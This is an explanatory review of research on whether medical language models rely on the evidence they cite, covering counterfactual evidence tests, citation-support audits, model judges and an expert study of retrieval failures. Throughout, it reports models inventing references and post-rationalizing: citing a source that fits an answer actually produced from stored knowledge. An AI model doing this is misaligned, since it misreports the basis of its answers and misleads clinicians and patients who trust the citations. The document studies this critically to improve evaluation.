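# Do medical language models use the evidence they cite? Clinical question answering, retrieval-based assistants and radiology report checking

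## What it means for a medical answer to rest on its evidence

A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. In medicine, people now use language models for three tasks in which the output should come from evidence that a reader can inspect. The first is answering doctors' clinical questions with short, cited answers, where the evidence is published trials, reviews that pool trials, and practice guidelines. The second is answering questions about one patient, where the evidence is the notes, test results and drug lists in that patient's hospital record. The third is drafting radiology reports or checking them for errors, where the evidence is the scan and any earlier scans and reports. Systems for this task are often vision-language models, which take images as well as text as input.

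Evaluations of these systems mostly test whether the output is correct and whether any cited sources support it. A system can pass both tests without having used the source it cites, and its good results then predict poorly how it will answer when the evidence supports an unexpected conclusion.

### From a question to a cited answer

A patient goes home after a heart attack with an ejection fraction of 45%. The ejection fraction is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that each beat pushes out; 50% or more counts as preserved, and 40 to 49% as mildly reduced. In the past few years, cardiologists have argued over whether a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and lowers its need for oxygen, would reduce such a patient's risk of death, another heart attack or heart failure.

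A language model can answer a medical question without any documents. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next word fragment well, which also lets it reproduce facts that recur in the training text. Stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge, is what a model learned in training and can state without supplied evidence. Its weakness in medicine is that it goes out of date. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected systematic reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, an organisation that revises its reviews as new trials appear. The verdict changed between versions for 512 of the 1,535 research questions that had more than one version of the review. The eight models in the study, all old by now, gave the outdated verdict on 32 to 41% of those 512 questions. Older reviews also appeared more often in the one training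 collection that the researchers could search, which is probably part of the reason.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a collection for passages and giving them to the model before it answers. It runs in four steps:

1. Software turns the question into a search query, either as keywords or as a list of numbers that stands for its meaning.
2. A search program ranks the passages in a collection, such as journal abstracts, by how well they match the query, and keeps the top few.
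3. Software numbers those passages and puts them into the model's input, with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
4. The model writes the answer one fragment at a time, citation numbers included.

Suppose the search finds a passage from *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure*, a review article that summarises a pooled analysis of 1,885 patients with ejection fractions of 40 to 49%. Over about three and a half years, 11% of the patients taking a beta-blocker died, had a new heart attack or developed heart failure, compared with 14% of those not taking one. The model writes that a beta-blocker probably lowers this patient's risk and adds the citation "[1]".

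The search can easily return irrelevant passages. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) cites earlier work in which the relevance of search results for medical test questions fell as low as 22%. The last step, in which the model writes the answer, matters more here. The model still uses its stored knowledge when it is given passages, so everything it writes depends on both its training and its input, in proportions that nobody can see from outside. The bracketed citation number is also generated text, not a record of where the answer came from.

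### Four properties of a cited answer

At least four separate things can be true of the answer about the beta-blocker:

- The answer is correct.
- The source exists, and the citation leads to it.
- The source supports the statement. A person who reads the source finds that it backs the sentence with the citation. This is citation support.
- The answer depended on the source. With different evidence in the input, the answer would have changed, and changed in the right way. This is evidence dependence.

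A reader with a library and enough time can check everything on this list except dependence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, two models produce identical outputs when asked for the capital of Germany, both answering "Berlin" and citing the same retrieved document. One model took the answer from the document, while the other produced it from stored knowledge and then cited the document because it agreed.

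The stakes are higher for the heart patient. Suppose a system was trained on a lot of older advice to give beta-blockers to nearly everyone after a heart attack, so it answers yes whatever the search returns. For the patient with an ejection fraction of 45%, that answer is correct on the pooled data, and the review it cites exists and supports it. But the answer doesn't depend on the review, and nobody would notice. Then a doctor asks about a patient at 60%. *Beta-blockers after myocardial infarction* (Jernberg, 2026) describes a trial, REDUCE-AMI, in which beta-blockers did not reduce deaths or heart attacks in patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or more. The system still answers yes and cites the closest source it can find.

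Even a careful reader of the first answer could not have spotted the trouble. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof. For any output and the full record of the steps that led to it, one can construct two systems that produce exactly that record on the original evidence and differ only when the evidence changes. The first then moves to the newly supported answer, while the second keeps the old one. A score that uses only the original run receives the same input for both, so it has to rate them equally. Finding out whether an answer depends on its evidence therefore takes at least one more run, with the evidence changed. According to *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the outputs are hardest to tell apart when the retrieved document overlaps with the training text. Much of the medical literature is public, so such overlap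 must be common.

### Changing the evidence and running the system again

In the second run, the tester either removes the evidence or edits it. Evidence removal means deleting the evidence or replacing it with irrelevant material. Counterfactual evidence is evidence edited to support a different answer, for instance by swapping the 11% and the 14% in the passage on beta-blockers. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the output changes after such an edit. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) reverses the main result in summaries of cancer trials and computes the flip rate.

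Under these tests, a good system's answer should change when the decisive evidence changes and stay the same when irrelevant text changes. Researchers had paired these two expectations before RAG. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) describes earlier work on explaining models' decisions in which researchers erased the most relevant parts of an input and expected a different decision, or erased the least relevant parts and expected the same one.

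An invented example shows how much the tests can add. Two systems, A and B, each answer 100 clinical questions from retrieved passages.

| Invented results, out of 100 questions | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with supporting citations, original passages | 85 | 85 |
| Correct answers with irrelevant passages | 80 | 40 |
| Answers that change after reversal of the decisive finding | 5 | 80 |

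An evaluation that used only the first row would find no difference between A and B. The second row shows that A could have answered most of the questions from stored knowledge, but it may still have used the passages. The reversal tests whether it did. On 95 questions, A gave the same answer even after the passage was changed to support the opposite one. B could answer 40 questions from stored knowledge, but only 20 of its answers stayed the same after the reversal. So on at least 20 of those 40 questions, B followed the passage rather than the answer it could have given without it.

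To show that B depends on the passages, its 80 changed answers still need a control, such as rewording an irrelevant sentence. If that also changed 80 answers, B would be erratic, and its flip rate would not show dependence. The new answers must also be the ones the edited passages support.

Zhang and Li's own experiment has this design, although it concerns laboratory biology, not patient care. They gave AI agents 18 questions about gene activity in single cells, each with a data file, and prepared versions of every file with the evidence intact, removed or reversed. Anthropic's Claude models gave the same answer 98% of the time after harmless edits, such as shuffling the order of the cells, and just as often when the test was simply repeated, so the changes seen when evidence was removed or reversed were not noise. These models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83%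 without any. The researchers counted an answer as grounded in evidence only if it was correct on the original file, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. By that standard, 41% of answers were grounded, compared with the 95% that were correct. Part of the reason seems to be that stored knowledge competes with the data. When the researchers replaced gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

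*The Hallucination Dependence Index*, by Gonehal, Wen and Novey, describes a clinical counterpart based on removal alone. Four models summarised 119 lung cancer cases with and without the evidence, under otherwise identical instructions. With the evidence, support for the models' claims ranged only from 82 to 93%. The index measures the fraction of a model's unsupported content that disappears when the evidence is supplied. It ranged from 0.34 to 0.98 and reversed the ranking that support alone would have given. A low value is not always bad. One model scored low because it mostly declined to write anything without evidence, which is what a doctor would want.

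A system can also fail both demands at once. *CLIR-Bench* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) edited the measurements in intensive-care records so that the correct answer changed, and the flip rates of all four groups of models were below 1.2%. Edits to irrelevant measurements often changed the answers. The models scored close to chance even on unedited records, so the result probably reflects an inability to read long tables of measurements at least as much as a preference for stored knowledge.

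### What these tests can get wrong

A model's answer may stay correct after a piece of evidence is removed because the same fact appears elsewhere. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined this in long reports, where a number in a chart often reappears in the text or the summary. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact had such a copy. They first masked the officially marked location, then also masked every copy they had found. Across four models, 41 to 56% of the answers stayed correct after the first masking but not after the second. A test that masked only the marked location would have misclassified all of those answers as independent of the document. The samples were small, about 25 to 32 questions per model, but the same problem applies to patient records, where successive notes repeat the same diagnosis. Even masking every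 copy does not show which one the model used.

A model can also answer a multiple-choice question correctly without the evidence for the correct option, by eliminating the others. In one task, Zhang and Li asked which of four genes marks the cells that line blood vessels, after deleting the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. One agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway because it was the only option left. The other three genes are well-known markers of other cells, so they could be ruled out. The answer did not rest on measurements of PECAM1, but it could still have rested on other data in the file.

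A changed answer is also ambiguous. Deleting words can make an input unlike anything in the training text, so the answer may change because the input is odd and not because information is missing. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) reviews the evidence for this. Editing the evidence raises a similar problem. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced dates in retrieved encyclopedia passages and counted how often a model kept the original date. One mid-sized model did so in 4.6% of cases when the dates moved by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved by 120 to 200 years. Its measured reliance on stored knowledge more than tripled, although only the plausibility of the edit had changed. A larger model gave the edited date in about a quarter of cases but added that the source looked wrong, which fits neither "used the passage" nor "ignored it".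 The edit also has to be complete. The study at first left the passages' titles unchanged, so a model could still find the true date there, and correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

Following the evidence is not always a virtue either. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the real treatments in trial reports with others, including heroin and mustard gas. The nine models they tested mostly accepted the results, whereas a doctor would doubt such a report. A high flip rate is therefore a good sign only when a sensible reader would believe the edits, such as one that changes a modest benefit to a modest harm.

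### When dependence matters most

System A's habit does little damage on old and settled questions, because stored knowledge and the literature agree. It becomes a problem when they disagree. *CLEAR* (2026), a study of how medical models weigh outside evidence, found that retrieval helped most where stored knowledge was weak and could even lower performance where it was already strong.

Whether an answer rests on its evidence is clearest when the evidence is new. The European Association of Urology's 2024 guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, the most common type of bladder cancer. The 2025 edition removed the recommendation after the drug's US approval for that use was withdrawn (*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, 2026). A model that has stored the 2024 advice gives the right answer only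 if the newer text overrides it. Supplying that text is not always enough. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models updated guidance. One small model recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses and fully incorporated it in 58.5%. The gap between these two rates was still 20 percentage points in the strongest model.

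When evidence is disputed, a system that favors one answer from the start can nearly always find a real source to support it. *Focused Update on Randomized Trials in Acute Coronary Syndromes* describes two large trials of beta-blockers after a heart attack that had different results, though both enrolled patients with ejection fractions of about 40% or more. In REBOOT-CNIC, with 8,438 patients, the drugs made no significant difference (hazard ratio 1.04, where 1 means equal risk). In BETAMI-DANBLOCK, with 5,574 patients, they lowered the rate of a broader set of bad outcomes (hazard ratio 0.85). An answer citing either trial alone would pass a check for citation support, but a doctor needs to know about both and why they might differ. *Treatment Effect of Beta-Blocker Therapy After Acute Myocardial Infarction* suggests that the results may differ because BETAMI-DANBLOCK had more patients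 with mildly reduced ejection fractions and fewer patients taking other protective drugs.

Facts about a single patient, such as this morning's potassium level or a scan the radiologist has just opened, are the extreme case because they cannot be in a model's training data. A model can still make a plausible guess from general medical knowledge, and the guess will often be right because most patients resemble other patients. But the answer to the beta-blocker question depends on one number from a heart scan. A system that gives the same answer at 45% and at 60% is, on present evidence, probably misadvising one of the two patients.

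## Do cited sources support medical statements? The SourceCheckup audit and its successors

Checking whether citations support an answer requires only the finished answer and the sources it cites, but it is slow because someone has to read each source and decide whether it backs each statement. SourceCheckup, a program from Stanford University, automates most of this work. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues published it in *Nature Communications* in 2025 as *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Other researchers have since audited newer models, applied stricter standards, and checked the citations that people write in clinical guidelines.

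### How SourceCheckup works

The Stanford researchers described an early version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article for the university's institute for human-centered AI. It works in four steps:

1. The program generates medical questions from three kinds of text: the Mayo Clinic's fact pages for patients, articles from UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and posts on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions.
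2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources as web addresses.
3. The program splits the answer into separate statements and opens each address.
4. GPT-4 compares the statements with the sources and decides whether each statement has support. In this role it is a model judge, meaning a language model that grades the output of another model.

The audit then reports three scores. Link validity is the share of links that open a real page. Statement support is the share of statements that at least one source in the same answer backs. Response support is the share of answers in which every statement has such a source. An answer with ten statements, nine of them backed, scores 90% on statement support and fails on response support. Statement support is lenient about citation placement, because any source in the answer counts even if it is attached to the wrong sentence.

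The 2024 version of SourceCheckup tested five models on 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statement and source. Only GPT-4 with web search looked for sources before answering. The other four produced web addresses from memory, and many of these did not work. GPT-4's search solved the problem of broken links, but up to 30% of its statements had no supporting source, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. Google's Gemini Pro did worst, with only 10% of its answers fully supported. All five models are now obsolete. The version published in *Nature Communications* covered seven models, and 50 to 90% of their answers lacked full support. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported.

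Unsupported statements seem to cluster in certain answers. More than half of GPT-4's answers were fully supported, but if each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only about 17% of five-statement answers would be. The type of question partly explains this. Only 30% of GPT-4's answers to questions from Reddit, which are often open-ended and span several fields of medicine, were fully supported.

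The scores give little indication of how serious a mismatch is. In one answer, GPT-4 recommended a first shock of 360 joules from a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. Its source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less energy. In another answer, GPT-4 stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, while its source reported that this assumption lacked support. The first source doesn't address the claim and the second contradicts it, but each counts as one unsupported statement. Source quality doesn't affect the score. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI and health misinformation, treats as a separate question whether a source's design, date and patient population make it adequate for the reader's purpose.

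### Newer models and a stricter standard

A doctor with two minutes can't search a long web page for the sentence that supports a claim, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked fourteen recent models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. They used GPT-4o-mini to write 222 questions, each from a known passage in one of four American guidelines on heart disease prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. For each question, every model received the same guideline sections. Software checked whether the quotations appeared in those sections, and a model judge decided whether they supported every detail of the claim. The table gives the results for six of the models.

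| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims that the quotation fully backs | Claims that the quotation or the supplied sections fully back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Most of the shortfall behind Claude Opus 5's 37% comes from quoting too little. In one answer, it wrote that a patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, but the quotation gave the dose and the purpose without the week. Claude models also write longer sentences, which need more evidence, although they scored below GPT-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. Complete mismatches were rare. Of the 7,049 claims with a genuine quotation across all fourteen models, the judge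 found 118 unsupported and 2 contradicted.

For the last column, which is the closest to SourceCheckup's statement support, the judge searched the supplied sections for whatever the quotation had left out. Eleven of the models scored between 82 and 93%, compared with about 70% for GPT-4o in the older audit, while three small models scored below 45%. Some of the improvement is probably real, but the test was also easier because the guidelines contained an answer to every question. The researchers call it close to a best case.

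Expert graders found a much wider spread at the 2025 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly competition for search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, in *Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track*, set out the rules. In the main task, systems answered 30 health questions from members of the public in at most 250 words. Each sentence could cite up to three abstracts from a collection of nearly 27 million in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index of biomedical papers. Experts judged how each cited abstract related to its sentence, and the organisers computed three rates:

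- Citation support rate: supporting citations divided by all citations.
- Citation coverage: sentences with at least one supporting citation divided by all sentences.
- Citation contradict rate: contradicting citations divided by all citations.

A system can raise its support rate by citing only when the match is obvious, so the organisers also report coverage. The University of Amsterdam entered two versions of one system. The version with the smaller model had a higher support rate than the version with the larger one (92% against 79%) but lower coverage (74% of its sentences against 88%).

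Experts fully assessed 17 entries. For every entry, they judged that at least 80% of the answers responded at least partly to the question, but the share of citations that supported their sentences ranged from 23% to 92%. One entry gave acceptable answers to 97% of the questions, although only 29% of its citations supported their sentences.

In a second task, systems had to find abstracts that contradict a given statement. The organisers' simple baseline scored highest, yet only 8% of the abstracts it proposed contradicted the statement. Systems this poor at finding opposing papers will tend to cite only one side of a dispute such as the one over beta-blockers.

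### Med-V1 and the citations that people write

People also cite papers that don't support their claims, so a model's error rate means little without a human rate for comparison. *Med-V1* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few measurements of the human rate. The paper introduces a verifier of the same name, a model that accepts or rejects a statement after comparing it with given evidence. Its training data came from a million PubMed abstracts. For each abstract, GPT-4o-mini wrote one claim that the abstract should support and one that it should refute. A search program then found ten related abstracts for each claim. Three language models rated pairs of claim and abstract on a five-point scale, from −2 for strong contradiction to +2 for strong agreement, and a vote decided the label. Most of these abstracts were not the one used to write the claim, so the data included many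 partial and neutral matches, as real citations do.

The researchers trained two small models on 1.5 million such pairs. Their accuracy on five existing test sets rose from about 51% to 73%, roughly level with GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Small models are useful here because auditing tens of thousands of citations with a large commercial model would be expensive.

They first used Med-V1 on answers to 40 medical questions from GPT-4o and GPT-5, which were told to cite sources in seven formats. In three formats common in medicine, 61 to 83% of citations matched a real PubMed article, compared with 45 to 50% in the APA and MLA styles. Most of the DOIs, the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles, were invalid. PubMed's own identification numbers always matched an article, because they are serial numbers and almost any plausible number belongs to one. However, the articles matched by these numbers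 failed to support the claim in 96% of cases for GPT-4o and 86% for GPT-5. For example, GPT-5 supported a statement about skin moisturisers with the number of a paper on imaging during keyhole surgery.

In the ordinary formats, GPT-5 was no more reliable per citation than GPT-4o. When a citation matched a real article, the article failed to support the claim in 43 to 56% of cases for GPT-4o and 45 to 53% for GPT-5. But GPT-5 made 19 to 36 claims per answer, depending on the format, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o, so it gave readers more supported claims and many more unsupported ones. Human experts averaged 10.3 claims per answer, all counted as supported in the comparison, so the human citations seem to have been assumed correct rather than tested.

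Jin and colleagues tested human citations in clinical guidelines. They collected 6,152 guideline articles from 2015 to 2025 and extracted about 57,000 statements that cite a single source. Med-V1 rated 54% of the sources as supporting the statement and about 5% as contradicting it. Two annotators reviewed 100 of the flagged contradictions and confirmed 32, more than half of which concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that exercise before a knee replacement improved patients' physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the small trial it cited had found no lasting benefit over those 12 weeks.

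If the sample is typical, sources contradict at least about 1.5% of the guideline statements that cite them. The true rate could be higher, because nobody reviewed the citations that Med-V1 had not flagged. The nearest figure for machine answers is the contradiction rate at TREC, which ranged from 1 to 7% across the 17 entries. Contradiction seems uncommon in both, and perhaps somewhat more common in machine answers, though the methods differ too much for a firm comparison. The guideline study gives no usable human rate for the more common fault, a source that doesn't contain the claim, because Med-V1's neutral category, which held about 41% of the citations, mixes real failures with claims that appear only in the body of the cited paper.

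The human baseline may also be getting worse. An audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers found a rising rate of invented references in the peer-reviewed literature, according to its abstract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*.

### Correcting an answer fact by fact

The same procedure can correct an answer before anyone reads it. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) have GPT-4o write an answer from retrieved guideline passages and split it into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense alone. An answer typically contains about seven. For each fact, the system runs a new search for seven passages, and GPT-4o labels the fact true or false. It rewrites the false ones, checks them again up to three times, and then rewrites the whole answer. Doctors and a medically trained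 scientist assessed the results on four sets of questions.

| Question set | False facts that the system caught | Flagged facts that were really false | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to tune the prompts (50) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer (60) | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a tumor board (40) | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
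| Neurology (65) | 52% | 86% | 8% | 3% |

On questions not used in tuning, the system missed about half of the false facts, but most of the facts it flagged were false. It helped most with the tumor board cases, which a hospital's specialists had discussed together and which no guideline passage answers directly. The paper's abstract mentions an 80% detection rate for hallucinations, the invented statements that most worry doctors, but that figure is for a different model, MedGemma, on the first set. GPT-4o caught 50%, 38%, 25% and 0% of hallucinations across the four sets. Hallucinations made up at most 2% of the facts, so each percentage is based on a handful of cases.

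Fact-checking also has to improve answers enough to justify generating and processing about ten times as much text as a single answer requires. On a separate test of adherence to guidelines, GPT-4o gained 1.1 points from fact-checking and 2.9 points from a simpler method, in which it criticised and rewrote its own answer. Fact-checking did better than the simpler method for MedGemma and a very small Llama model.

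### How far to trust the judge

In SourceCheckup, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements alongside their sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is reassuring, but the comparison slightly favors the model. A consensus cancels out individual mistakes, so another competent doctor would also agree with it more often than with any one colleague.

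Zhang and colleagues tested their judge on 70 cases and measured its agreement with two human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.85 between the two annotators. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, though they worked without seeing the judge's verdicts. The test also used about the easiest form of the task, comparing one sentence with a short quotation.

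With whole abstracts, the TREC results are much less encouraging. The organisers had both a model judge, Llama 3.3, and experts score the same 17 entries. The judge gave every entry a higher support rate than the experts did, averaging 89% against their 63%. It gave 77% to an entry the experts scored at 29%. Gupta and colleagues see broad agreement between the two methods, and the weakest entries did score low on both. But the judge barely distinguished between entries near the top. It gave two of them 94.4% and 93.8%, while the experts gave them 52% and 73%. In an audit that relied on this judge alone, most systems would have appeared to have nearly solved the problem.

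An AI judge can also flag many citations and still miss ones that people fail. *Human-AI Agreement in Citation Validation of an AI-Generated Subspecialty Anesthesiology Knowledge Base* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ratings of 570 citations from OpenEvidence, a medical assistant for clinicians. The AI flagged 48% of the citations and caught 62% of the 74 that people had failed, only modestly better than the 48% it would be expected to catch by flagging at random. The AI and human ratings agreed 86% of the time on whether a citation failed outright, but this was because both passed most citations, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.06.

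The human judgments used as the standard are also inconsistent. Three annotators with biomedical training rated 100 of Med-V1's training pairs and then discussed their differences to reach a consensus. Their initial ratings matched that consensus in only 54, 57 and 69 cases on the five-point scale, and in 73 to 78 cases when the researchers merged the scale into support, neutral and contradiction. A difference of a few percentage points between two audits may therefore not be meaningful.

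Another problem with cheaper automatic scorers is that good results on one dataset predict little about results on the next. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested eight of them against human labels on general, non-medical questions. It used AUROC, the chance that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above a randomly chosen unsupported one, where 0.5 is guessing. A model trained to recognise when one text implies another was the best of the eight on short factual claims, at 0.90. On a set of long answers it fell to 0.53, while a scorer based on word similarity reached 0.91. None of the eight stayed close to the best on every dataset. A prompted language model avoided such large drops, but it cost about a hundred times as much and was not always the best either. Medical answers are long and technical, so auditors should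 test a scorer on medical answers before using it.

The verdict also depends on how much of the source the judge can read. Med-V1 reads only titles and abstracts, and the TREC collection holds only abstracts. A dose adjustment or a rare side effect may appear only in the full paper, and then a correct citation looks unsupported. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from weather research of how much abstracts can leave out. A search for one technical term returned 11 articles from an index of titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 from Google Scholar, which searches full texts, although the two also cover different collections.

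Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text directly in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*. Three models, including GPT-5, assessed whether flaws in 97 clinical trials could have biased the results. For each assessment, a keyword search picked five passages from the trial report, and GPT-5 judged whether they supported it. Depending on the type of flaw, 78 to 98% of the assessments agreed with human reviewers on a simplified yes-or-no scale, but only 60 to 65% had support in the passages. Support rose as the number of passages increased from one to three to five, the most tested, so some of the missing evidence was probably elsewhere in the reports. But support also depended on the assessments themselves. When GPT-5 made them with minimal reasoning, support fell from 66 to 56%, although the search worked about as well as before.

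### Support without reading

A perfect judge with the full text of every source would still be grading only the finished answer, not whether the model had used the sources. In SourceCheckup's first round, four of the five models had no web search, so they had not opened any of the pages they listed. Even the worst of these four produced fully supported answers 10% of the time. Their statements and web addresses both came from stored knowledge, so no answer could have depended on the pages. These fully supported answers received the same full marks as answers written with the page in the model's input.

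In atomic fact-checking, the passage shown next to each fact comes from a search that ran after GPT-4o had written the fact. The passage may well support the fact, but it is not necessarily what the model used to write it. Researchers use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model writes a statement from stored knowledge and then attaches a source that fits.

An audit can also underestimate how much a model uses its sources, when the model takes a claim from one passage and quotes another. Zhang and colleagues found that the supplied guideline sections fully supported 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims that its quotations had only partly supported. They conclude that many such claims rest on the sections and that the models quoted too little. That is plausible, but these guidelines are public, and a model could have learned much of their advice in training. Researchers could test where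 the claim about aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation came from by changing the 12 to 16 in the supplied section and asking again. A model that was using the section would write 16.

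## Where retrieval fails: an expert study of 800 medical answers

When a required fact is missing from a cited answer, either the search didn't find it or the model received it and left it out. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts label the retrieved passages as well as the answers. The same models gave slightly better answers without retrieval.

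### A checklist of required facts

The researchers took 100 questions patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 practice cases for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered every question with and without retrieval, which gave 800 answers. For the runs with retrieval, a search program called MedCPT picked 16 passages from a collection of PubMed articles, textbooks, clinical guidelines, Wikipedia and the medical reference work StatPearls. The researchers asked the models for references both with and without retrieval.

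The unit of measurement was the must-have statement, a single fact that an adequate answer has to contain. For the patients' questions, doctors had already marked these facts in expert answers. For the exam cases, GPT-4o extracted them from experts' written explanations. A medical student checked seven of these cases and agreed with 81% of GPT-4o's choices. The 200 questions had 1,925 must-have statements, nearly ten each.

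A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one or more must-have statements. Passages that supported only true but optional details counted as irrelevant, so the relevance figures below are not comparable with the citation support rates from SourceCheckup or TREC.

Eighteen annotators made 80,482 judgments. Nine medical students compared passages with must-have statements and matched the models' references to passages, and nine residents and fellows assessed the answers. Different annotators then repeated a sample of the work. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.926 for matching references, 0.757 for the relevance of passages and 0.742 for whether an answer contained a required fact, but only 0.512 for whether a statement was true.

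That last figure makes the absolute error rates uncertain. The comparison between answers with and without retrieval is less affected, because the same doctor rated all four answers to a question, so any strictness applied to all of them. The doctor also saw the answers in random order, without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval.

### From the search to the answer

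Both models received the same passages, so they differ only from the point at which they chose what to cite.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 21.8% | 21.8% |
| Must-have statements that the retrieved passages covered | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Must-have statements that the cited passages covered | 30.6% | 22.1% |

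The largest loss came at the first step, retrieval. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. Only about 15% of the passages retrieved for exam cases were relevant, a lower share than for patients' questions. MedCPT ranks passages by how closely their meaning resembles the question, but the passage needed to answer a difficult case may not resemble it at all. For example, a description of a child's fever and rash does not contain the name of the disease, and the useful passage may be about a test that distinguishes between two diseases not named in the question. Ranking by similarity can also return passages on an unrelated subject. For a question about whether poison ivy is contagious, the search returned passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book villain.

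The models were somewhat selective, since the passages they cited were about twice as likely to be relevant as retrieved passages in general. But most citations still pointed to passages with none of the required facts. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama-3.1-8B little more than a quarter. Some references matched none of the 16 retrieved passages, which means the models had produced them from stored knowledge. The annotators could not confirm that some references existed, and Llama-3.1-8B wrote many more of these than GPT-4o did.

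The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68.0% without retrieval to 62.0% with it. A single false statement was enough for an answer to fail, and answers averaged about 20 statements. The drop is only 12 answers out of 200, on the measure where annotators agreed least, so it would be weak evidence of harm by itself. It is more convincing because accuracy and completeness both fell for both models. For Llama-3.1-8B, coverage of the must-have statements fell by about 5 percentage points.

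### Did the passages cause the errors?

The comparison with and without retrieval is an experiment, since the model and the question stayed the same. Tracing an error or omission to a specific passage is harder. Kim and colleagues sorted the must-have statements into three groups: those for which the search found a supporting passage and the model cited it, those for which the search found one but the model did not cite it, and those for which the search found nothing. For each group, they checked how often the answer contained the statements and how often the same model's answer without retrieval had contained them.

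The model left out required facts more often when it didn't cite the supporting passage, or when the search never found it, than when it cited the passage. In some of these cases, the model had included the fact when it answered without any passages. In the first version of the paper, completeness fell by over 6% when the search found nothing relevant. Statements that cited an irrelevant passage were also less often true than statements that cited a relevant one, by over 8% for Llama-3.1-8B in the first version.

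Retrieved passages may well crowd out stored knowledge. A model given 16 passages would then write about what they contain and drop facts it would otherwise have mentioned. This is a natural explanation, but these groups cannot establish it because the researchers formed them from the finished answers. With post-rationalization, the model cites a passage because the fact is already in the answer. Familiar facts also appear in more passages and are easier to recall from training. The comparison with answers written without retrieval accounts for that difference in difficulty, but not for post-rationalization. The annotators established which passage a reference pointed to, not whether the model had used it.

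Some errors are easier to trace to the retrieved passages than others. GPT-4o told a patient that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body absorbs the drug. The study had used 400 mg but did not examine which dose was safest. The matching number suggests that the error came from the passage, but it could also have come from training, since 400 mg is a common dose that will have appeared many times in any model's training data. Llama-3.1-8B's answer to the question about poison ivy included material about the comic-book character, which most likely came from the passages.

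### Two repairs

The researchers then tried one fix for the search and one for the choice of evidence. In query reformulation, the fix for the search, the model first answers the question without passages, and its reasoning and provisional answer become the search query. Searching for a suspected disease by name is much easier than searching for a list of symptoms.

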